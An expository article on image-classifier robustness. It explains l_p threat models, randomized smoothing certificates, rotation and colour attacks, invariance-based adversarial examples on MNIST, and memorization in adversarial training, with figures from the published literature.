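# Threat models beyond l_p-bounded perturbations: distribution shift, sampling variation and adversarial patches

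## Classifiers, l_p balls and what a certificate promises

A classifier's robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Research on robustness developed around perturbations so slight that a person comparing the original and altered images would hardly notice them. Researchers measure the size of these perturbations with a family of mathematical distances, the l_p norms. For some classifiers, they can prove, image by image, that no perturbation below a given size will change the prediction. Classifiers also fail in ways that such a proof does not cover. Photographs from a new place or a later year differ from those in the training data (distribution shift). Newly drawn data differ from the training sample even when they come from the same source (sampling variation). An attacker can also put a small, plainly visible sticker into a scene (an adversarial patch).

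### Classifiers, samples and scores

A classifier is a function f that maps an input to one of k labels. For a colour image the input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that inputs and true labels come in pairs (x, y) from a data distribution D. Nobody can write D down, but one can draw examples from it. Training fits the classifier to one finite sample of such pairs, the training set. What its builder cares about is the population accuracy, the probability of a right answer on a fresh pair:

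population accuracy = P(f(x) = y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

Accuracy on the training set is usually higher than population accuracy, and researchers call the difference the generalization gap. They estimate population accuracy on a test set, a second sample that isn't used in training. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the random error of this estimate with 10,000 test images at no more than one percentage point either way, for a 95% confidence interval. This assumes that nobody has used the test images to choose between classifiers.

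"Accuracy" on its own means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the true label. Older work on large datasets often reports top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true label is among the classifier's first five choices.

Two image datasets recur throughout the field. The first, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The second is ImageNet, in which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In papers on robustness, however, the name nearly always refers to the subset used for an annual competition, which has 1000 categories and one label per image. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes the 2012 edition as having 1.3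 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Most papers use the validation images as the test set. The best models that Recht and colleagues examined reached 98.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.9% on ImageNet.

### The l_p game

Classifiers with high scores of this kind can still be fooled by very small changes to an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled every altered picture "ostrich", though each looked the same as its original. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is much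 less effective than adversarial changes. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to handwritten digits, the images were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified.

The term has since also acquired a wider meaning, and only that meaning covers patches. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a correctly classified image and however large the change.

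A norm measures the size of a change. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and an attacker changes them to (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The perturbation δ is (0.3, 0, −0.4).

- Its l_0 norm is the number of pixels that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- Its l_2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- Its l_infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

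The l_p ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all inputs x + δ for which the l_p norm of δ is at most ε. The choice of p affects which images the ball contains. Brightening all three pixels by 0.4 gives the same l_infinity norm as before but an l_2 norm of 0.69, so the brighter image lies on the edge of the same l_infinity ball and well outside the l_2 ball of radius 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, in a real image, an l_2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1000 pixels by 8 levels each.

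With a norm in hand one can write down a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker (or nature) may change about the inputs, what is known about the classifier, and what counts as success. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the literature on defences and found that well over fifty papers share one set of rules, often without stating it. The defender trains a classifier and fixes it. The attacker, who in many papers knows everything about that classifier, then receives a random input x with its correct label y, and may add any perturbation of norm at most ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label; in the targeted version it has to be a particular wrong label. The defender's score is

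robust accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ of norm at most ε), with (x, y) drawn from D.

This formula takes the worst case only over δ. The starting image x is still drawn at random, so robust accuracy, like population accuracy, is an average over the data distribution. In practice an attack searches the ball imperfectly, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues cite 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than their inventors had reported once others tested them with stronger attacks.

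*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training as this game. For each training image, an attack looks for the perturbation within the ball that most increases the loss (the penalty for wrong answers), and the training step then reduces the loss on the perturbed image. The aim is to find parameters θ that minimise the average over D of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ.

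Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already trained on adversarial examples made by a fast, simple method. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 with a stronger, multi-step attack kept 46% accuracy against that kind of attack with full access to the network. But this figure measures accuracy only against the attacks that were tried. A better attack might lower it, and no amount of testing can rule that out, which is why researchers want a proof.

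### The radius that randomized smoothing yields

In the l_p setting, a certificate is a proof that the prediction at x is the same for every input in a ball around x. Getting one by analysing a network's layers takes a lot of computation. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, the methods that decide exactly whether a class-changing perturbation exists had not gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, far fewer than ImageNet requires. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by treating the network as a black box. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the label that comes up most often.

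Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label at every x + δ whose perturbation has an l_2 norm below

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99.

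The argument runs as follows. Moving the image from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ the old and new clouds overlap a great deal. The vote can therefore shift only so far. How far depends on f, about which one knows nothing except p_A and p_B, so the proof looks for the least favourable f consistent with those numbers. For the winning label this turns out to be a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, since then the shift carries as many copies as possible across the boundary. (The tool is a relative of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another.) With that worst f, the winner's probability drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 norm. By the same reasoning the runner-up can climb to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) at most. The winner stays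 ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives r. The bound is also tight. Someone who knows only the two probabilities cannot certify a larger ball, because for any longer δ there is a base classifier which fits them and for which the prediction changes.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, and a quarter of their difference gives a certified radius of about 1.16. The radius shrinks as the vote becomes closer, to 0.64 for 0.9 against 0.1 and 0.13 for 0.6 against 0.4. The noise is much larger than the perturbation it guards against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector at σ = 0.5 has an l_2 norm of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. An ordinary network would mostly fail on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained their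 base classifiers on noisy images.

A radius of 1.16 also covers less than it seems to when the attacker measures size in another norm. If every value in that picture may change, an l_2 norm of 1.16 allows about 0.003 per value, less than one brightness level out of 255. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the general conversion between norms and warns that certifying in a different norm from the attacker's can create unfounded confidence.

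Nobody knows p_A exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and they took p_B to be at most 1 − p_A. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. With 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy receives the same label. Each certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet. Later methods are faster, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

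Such results are usually reported as certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The three classifiers had ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%, because a larger σ allows a larger radius but causes more mistakes on clean images.

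Certified accuracy is an average over test images, which stand in for D. The theorem applies to any x, but the 37% figure applies to images from the distribution that supplied those 500. On other kinds of photographs, the base classifier may vote less decisively or for the wrong label, and the theorem doesn't limit how far certified accuracy can then fall. Even if D stays fixed, a sample of 500 leaves an uncertainty of about four points either way.

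A certificate also does not guarantee that the predicted label is correct. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns every input to one class, with an estimated probability of 0.75 everywhere. Every prediction would receive a certificate, and most would be wrong. In an experiment, the researcher has the true labels and leaves wrong predictions out of the count. A deployed system does not have those labels, and an adversarial example that has already fooled the classifier can receive a valid certificate.

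### Five action spaces and the three threats

The l_p ball is one model of what an attacker may do, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a broader range. They call the set of inputs available to an attacker the action space and distinguish five kinds, according to who picks the starting point and what the attacker's changes must preserve.

| Action space | Starting point | Constraint on the attacker | Example |
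|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Random draw from the data distribution | A person must be unable to tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Random draw from the data distribution | The content must survive, e.g. the same person in the picture | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input must look real to a person | Disguising a face to get past a camera that checks for banned visitors while guards look on |
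| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input must carry some payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The l_p game comes closest to the first row, the one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attack that needs it.

An adversarial patch belongs in the second row. The attacker replaces a small region of the image and leaves the rest alone, so a person still sees what was there before. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of an ImageNet image, that changes each of its values by 0.5 has an l_2 norm of about 43, far above the radius of 1.16 worked out above. This is the only one of the three threats that always involves an attacker, since somebody has to compute the contents of the patch.

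Sampling variation causes errors even without an attacker, because any classifier whose population accuracy is below 100% will err on some inputs drawn from D. An attacker can exploit this with what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, submitting an unchanged input and hoping that the classifier gets it wrong. The l_p rules allow this, since they permit a perturbation of zero. Against the smoothed ImageNet classifier with 57% ordinary accuracy, the attack succeeds about 43% of the time. Attackers in the last three rows, who choose their own inputs, can do better still by trying natural images until one is misclassified. In a dissent within the same paper, co-author Goodfellow argues that the frequency of errors on random test data matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it at will, so a rare but predictable failure may be worse than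 a common haphazard one. The disagreement seems to be mostly about which deployment one has in mind.

Distribution shift has no row in the table because the table classifies attackers, and a shift can happen without one. Its inputs most resemble those in the third row: they are real and look real, but they come from a distribution other than D. Shift breaks the assumption that the starting point is a draw from D, which the first two rows and every figure for certified accuracy rely on. An attacker can exploit a shift by choosing a place, season or camera for which the classifier does badly. When there is no attacker, the defender has an advantage that Gilmer and colleagues bring out by asking which side moves first. A process that does not depend on the classifier, as is usually the case with weather and new cameras, produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples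 from it and retrain. The defender loses this advantage against an attacker who waits to see the retrained classifier before choosing the next input.

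## Label-preserving changes outside the l_p ball

Robustness in an l_p ball requires a model to make the same prediction for every input in the ball. This requirement makes sense only if a person would give all those inputs the same label as the image at the centre. That assumption is safe when the ball is small, but a small ball excludes many label-preserving changes, which are changes, visible or not, that would not alter the label a person gives the image. A larger ball includes more of these changes, but eventually it also includes images that a person would label differently.

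### Moving an edge by one pixel

In a 224 by 224 colour picture whose left half is black (0) and right half is white (1), moving the boundary one pixel to the left turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white. Each pixel has three values, so 672 values change by 1. The difference has an l_infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an l_2 norm of √672, or about 26, yet nobody looking at the two pictures would see it. A black-and-white edge is an extreme case, but a faint edge with a step of only 0.2 still gives an l_2 norm of 5.2, and a photograph has many edges. Both l_2 norms exceed the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier randomized smoothing example, where the vote was 0.99 against 0.01.

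Much more drastic changes fit within a distance of 26. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, using perturbations with l_2 norms of 19 and 22. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible in both photographs. A radius large enough to include the shifted edge therefore also includes images in which the object has been replaced, so no choice of radius gets both cases right.

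The perturbations a certificate covers depend on its norm as well as its radius. If a perturbation changes d values, its l_2 norm is at most √d times its l_infinity norm, with equality when every value changes by the same amount. An l_2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every perturbation with an l_infinity norm up to r/√d, and this is the largest l_infinity radius it guarantees. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so the l_2 radius of 1.16 in the earlier example guarantees an l_infinity radius of only 0.003.

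Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that an l_p certificate of radius r guarantees an l_q radius of r · d^(1/q − 1/p) when q is larger than p. When q is smaller than p, the guaranteed radius is still r, because the l_q norm of a perturbation is at least its l_p norm.

### Rotated, shifted and recoloured images

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured how well ordinary classifiers withstand changes of this kind. The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction (3 pixels on CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet). Black pixels fill the gaps at the border. The attacker therefore chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts.

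They compared four ways of choosing the rotation angle and the two shifts. The simplest was a single random draw, and a slightly stronger attack kept the worst of ten draws. An exhaustive search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The last attack used the gradient method that works well for l_p-bounded perturbations, repeatedly adjusting the angle and shifts to raise the loss.

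| Images on which the standard network was tested | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 grid points | 2.8% | 31.4% |

With full access to the network, the gradient search did about as well as a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks where such a search gets stuck. The angles that fool a classifier also fall in several separate ranges rather than one continuous range. An attacker can make ten random guesses without any knowledge of the network, but a tester can't rely on gradient search, the main tool of the l_p literature.

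Shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, which could lower accuracy by removing the object. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues gave every image a black border wide enough that nothing was lost and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) observe in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that black borders and tilted objects can make rotated images look unnatural, but this does not change the label. Shifts without any rotation also lowered accuracy, to 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on ImageNet.

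The row for one random transformation shows that CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by more than 30 points, to 60.9%, even without an attacker choosing the transformation. Objects in real photographs are not always centred and level, but their tilts are not spread evenly over 60 degrees, so 60.9% is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

Training on transformed images helps somewhat. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training images, accuracy under the grid search rose to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached only 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged images fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under attack to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. It didn't reduce accuracy on unchanged ImageNet images, but it took about six times as long. Combining this training with a vote over several slightly rotated and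 shifted copies of each input raised the figures to 82% and 56%. Adversarial training against l_infinity perturbations left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 6%. All of these accuracies were measured under an attack that tries only grid points, so a transformation between two of them may still cause an error.

An attacker can change an image's colours even more without changing its correct label. Hosseini and Poovendran described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (brightness). They shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving brightness unchanged. They first tried changing only the hue, then widened the range of saturation shifts with each attempt, stopping at the first error or after 1000 attempts. The attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the first attempt caused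 an error on more than 14% of the images. A network of the same type trained on colour-shifted images had 69.1% accuracy under this attack and 89.9% on ordinary images.

Hosseini and Poovendran base their claim that colour changes preserve the label on how the altered images look and on research into human "shape bias", the tendency to name things by shape rather than colour. The claim is plausible for frogs and lorries but would fail for a traffic-light classifier, so whether a change preserves labels depends on the task.

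Later attacks recolour an image more selectively than a uniform shift of hue does. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) steers a network trained to colour photographs, which produces smooth patches of colour that follow the outlines of objects. Some of the errors make sense in hindsight. Added green pushed an ImageNet classifier towards "golf cart", since photographs of golf carts are full of grass, and a blue tint apparently pushed it towards "tench" (a fish).

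*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) separates whether people notice such changes from whether they would relabel the image. Under its definition, an attack must leave the human label unchanged, and people's average rating of how modified the altered images look must stay within a small tolerance (0.2 in the study) of their rating for real images. The study tested six attacks on 346 participants. Three altered colours and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator, and all six failed the second condition. This is evidence against papers' claims that such images are indistinguishable from real ones. It does not justify limiting threat models to the l_p ball, because many attackers don't need to go unnoticed. For example, someone who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter needs viewers to be able to follow the fight, but those viewers will tolerate odd colours.

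### Balls that contain another class

Enlarging the ball to capture more of these changes fails, as Gilmer and colleagues show with an attack on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack can change the background freely but leaves the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. It reduced the accuracy of the best l_infinity defence of the time to 0%. A ball large enough to contain the attacked images would also have contained images of other digits.

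Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε*(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes x a clear example of another class to a human. Suppose a classifier's prediction is constant on a ball around x.

- If the radius is below ε*(x), the classifier may still err on label-preserving changes that lie further out. It is then too sensitive.
- If the radius is above ε*(x), the ball contains an image that people assign to another class, and the classifier gives it the old label. It is too invariant, and the image is an invariance-based adversarial example.

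A distance measure would remove the dilemma if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But anyone with such a measure could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

To test real classifiers, the researchers built invariance-based examples for MNIST. Their program takes a test digit and finds the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the test digit towards that match within the permitted norm. For the l_0 norm, it also tries parts of the change separately to leave out unnecessary pixels. One of the researchers made a further set by hand in an image editor.

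Forty people labelled the resulting images, mixed with ordinary digits, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. In the l_0 norm, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In the l_infinity norm, it succeeded on 21 of 100 at radius 0.3 and on 37 at radius 0.4. The handmade images succeeded 88% of the time at radius 0.4.

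Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at an l_infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had made at this radius, the network returned the original test label 96 times, roughly as its certificate would suggest, but its answers matched the human labels on only 63. On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for these images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

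Undefended networks did better on these digits. Of the 21 that the program had converted at radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it to none. The sample is small, but the pattern also held at radius 0.4 and for the l_0 norm. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that, on MNIST, training against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on invariance-based ones within the same ball.

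A network can be this invariant and still score well on the test set partly because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit will therefore undo almost any change of up to 0.4. It will also delete a new grey stroke of strength 0.4 that a person reads as part of the digit.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the general mechanism with an artificial task. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is either +0.5 or −0.5, so a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse it. In the cleaned-up data used for training and testing, a second feature, which is either +1 or −1, almost always has the same sign. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores highly, even under l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.99, although it ignores the feature that determines the label. Tramèr and colleagues found that training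 on rotated and shifted digits reduces the problem on MNIST but doesn't remove it.

It is less clear how much this matters outside MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. They cite work in which an l_infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which a change of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10. Certified radii on ImageNet are much smaller. The largest in the earlier examples, an l_2 radius of 3.0, is enough to change 12 pixels by half of the brightness range. For photographs, then, the certified balls are mostly too small, but anyone who succeeds in enlarging them could make them too large.

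### Who needs an invisible perturbation

Both failures matter because real attackers may not keep to small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues found no real attack in which the changed input has to be indistinguishable from the original. In many of their cases subtlety helped the attacker by giving better deniability or letting the attack go on for longer, but an attacker who failed with an invisible change could always try a visible one or start from a different input.

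Their best-known example is the stop sign. Papers on defences often motivate the l_p game with an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a sign so that self-driving cars misread it. These alterations take expertise and effort, and may not work on the car's actual classifier, in different light or from another angle. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so the car's designers must deal with missing signs anyway.

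Gilmer and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for other attacks. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a clear spray that overexposes the license plate in photographs. The spray also works when a human reviews the picture. An intruder who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard will prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses that fool only the camera.

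This argument is about the attacker's effort, and it is strongest for physical objects. Subtle changes take much less effort for someone who uploads image files and can run a program on them. An altered sign may also stay up for months, whereas a toppled one attracts a repair crew. Even so, the person uploading files gains nothing by keeping changes within a particular norm. Gilmer and colleagues add that many of the defences they reviewed raise the error rate on ordinary test images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the performance of the best networks with l_infinity certificates on ordinary inputs as still far from ideal.

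A certificate is also of limited use to the classifier's operator because it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct or that the input is clean, as Cullen and colleagues stress. The MNIST experiments add a case where a prediction that was originally right became wrong because the true label changed within the ball.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable signal for an operator is a missing certificate. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because attackers can use a published radius to narrow their search. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other safeguards. The paper supports this prediction with argument rather than observations of operators.

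### Small balls as a test, and certificates for rotation

Researchers who work on l_p robustness have two good replies. The first is that, as Gilmer and colleagues recount, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small balls as a toy problem that is easy to score, not as a description of attackers. Nobody can label every possible image, but an image extremely close to a test image can safely be given the same label. A classifier that changes its answer within such a distance has therefore made a mistake. In this sense, stability on small balls is a necessary condition for a good classifier, provided that the radius stays below ε*(x), and it is exactly defined.

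Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that the solutions had not carried over, because the best methods simply optimised the score. Goodfellow maintains in a note to the same paper that studying small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals how networks fail.

The other reply is that a certificate can cover changes outside an l_p ball. Ordinary smoothing can't handle a rotation or a change in brightness because, as *TSS* (2020) explains, the l_p norm of such a change is too large. But these changes have very few parameters, so *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to parameterized transformations by adding random noise to their parameters.

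Brightness is the simplest case. Let T_b(x) be the image x with b added to every value, and assume that nothing clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. To classify x, draw many offsets b from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, run the base classifier on each T_b(x), and return the label that wins the vote. If an attacker has already changed the brightness by c, the base classifier receives T_b(T_c(x)), which equals T_(b+c)(x). All the attacker has done is to move the cloud of random offsets by c. The proof for pixel noise dealt with exactly this situation, only in many more dimensions, so the same formula holds and the vote cannot change as long as

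|c| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.2 and a vote of 0.99 against 0.01, the limit is about 0.47. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 0.4 is within this limit, even though the change has an l_2 norm of 155, more than 130 times the radius of 1.16.

Results on ImageNet are good for changes of this type. *General Lipschitz* (2023) compares several smoothing methods and reports certified accuracy of 67% to 68% when the attacker can multiply the contrast by any factor from 0.6 to 1.4, and 59% to 62% when the attacker can also shift the brightness by up to 0.4.

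Rotation is harder because digital rotations do not add up exactly. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, and software fills in the grid by blending neighbouring values. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 blends twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30. A proof has to bound this interpolation error. One method is to compute ordinary l_2 certificates for a series of transformed images, then prove that every transformed image in between lies within the certified radius of one of them.

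For the black-and-white edge, a horizontal shift by a fraction t of a pixel, with blending, changes one column by t, which gives an l_2 norm of about 26t. If the series has an image every 0.08 pixels, every shift in the range is within 0.04 pixels of an image in the series, and the difference has a norm of at most 1.04. If the classifier labels each image in the series correctly with a certified radius of 1.16, it is right for every shift in the range. Covering shifts of up to 3 pixels either way takes 76 certificates. Covering vertical shifts as well would take 76², or 5776, and an image with more edges would need a finer series.

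*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* reports certified robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. *GSmooth* (2022) obtained the first non-zero certified accuracies for several kinds of blur and for pixelation, and found that these changes are harder to certify than changes such as translation.

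A separate line of work analyses the network's layers instead of sampling at random. An early method, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network as extra layers whose input is the angle or the shift. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) explains that this lets researchers reuse verification tools written for norm balls, because an interval of angles is a small ball in one dimension. That paper deals with scenes in which several objects undergo different transformations at once.

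Other methods enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines as the angle varies, then pass these bounds through the network. To be sure that the value never crosses the lines, they use a limit on how fast it can change with the angle (a Lipschitz constant). *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, refines this approach for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and reports tighter bounds and faster computation than earlier tools. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach from movements within the image plane to changes in the camera's viewpoint, which an l_p ball cannot model directly.

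These certificates apply to single images, and bounds on accuracy over a whole distribution require different methods. They also cover only transformations that someone has written as a formula with a few parameters, which includes rotation and contrast changes but not a bag over a stop sign. As with the radius of an l_p ball, the range of each parameter must be small enough to preserve the label, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

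## Why a classifier that fits its training sample errs on new samples

A certificate for an l_p ball, a rotation or a change in contrast covers only inputs close to an existing image, and new images are usually far from existing ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so if two photographs differ by a typical 0.1 per value, the l_2 distance between them is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A common l_2 radius for certified CIFAR-10 classifiers is 36/255, or about 0.14. A classifier can therefore have a certificate at every training image and still do badly on new photographs from the same source.

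### A classifier that memorizes its training images

An extreme case is a classifier built from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a radius r small enough that training images with different labels are more than 2r apart. It gives any input within r of a training image that image's label, and it labels every other input "frog".

This classifier gives the correct label everywhere within distance r of each training image, so its certified accuracy on the training set is 100% at radius r. A new photograph is almost certainly farther than r from every training image, and the classifier labels it "frog". Since a tenth of the test images are frogs, accuracy on new images is about 10%, no better than guessing. The wrong answers are also certified, at larger radii than the answers on the training set. For example, a test image at a distance of 5 from the nearest training image can move by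 almost 5 before the answer changes. Certificates on training images therefore cannot rule out such a classifier.

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) analyse a less crude version. It also returns the stored label inside each ball around a training image, but elsewhere it uses an ordinary network that is accurate on natural images and easy to fool with small perturbations. The combined classifier is accurate on unperturbed new images and perfectly robust on the training images, but an attacker can still fool it by perturbing new images.

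Li and Li also compare the sizes of the networks required. Adding the stored balls to an ordinary network takes extra parameters roughly in proportion to the number of training images times the number of values per image, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10 before constants and logarithms. For some data distributions, the number of parameters needed for robustness on new images grows exponentially with the number of values per image. This is a worst-case result, and photographs may be easier, but it suggests why training might end in memorization, which can reduce the training loss with far fewer parameters.

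Real networks can memorize in this way. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained networks adversarially against l_infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. A network trained with the TRADES method still reached almost 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images.

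The standard method of Mądry and colleagues did not converge on random labels, which Dong and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients. TRADES, which did converge, has a separate loss term for unperturbed images, and the network memorizes those images first. The standard method trains on perturbed images from the start. When Dong and colleagues added a similar term to the standard method and then phased it out, that method converged too.

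### Hoeffding's bound and the training set

A test set exposes the memorizing classifier at once, and a standard inequality gives the accuracy of that check. Suppose that a classifier with population accuracy a is fixed before anyone draws the test images, and that it gets a share â of n independent test images right. Hoeffding's bound limits the probability that the two differ by t or more:

P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

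Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives t = 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the test score is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population accuracy. The bound holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. A calculation specific to right-or-wrong answers gives the slightly smaller margin of one percentage point that Recht and colleagues state.

The bound also covers certified accuracy, with an image scoring 1 if it counts towards that figure and 0 otherwise.

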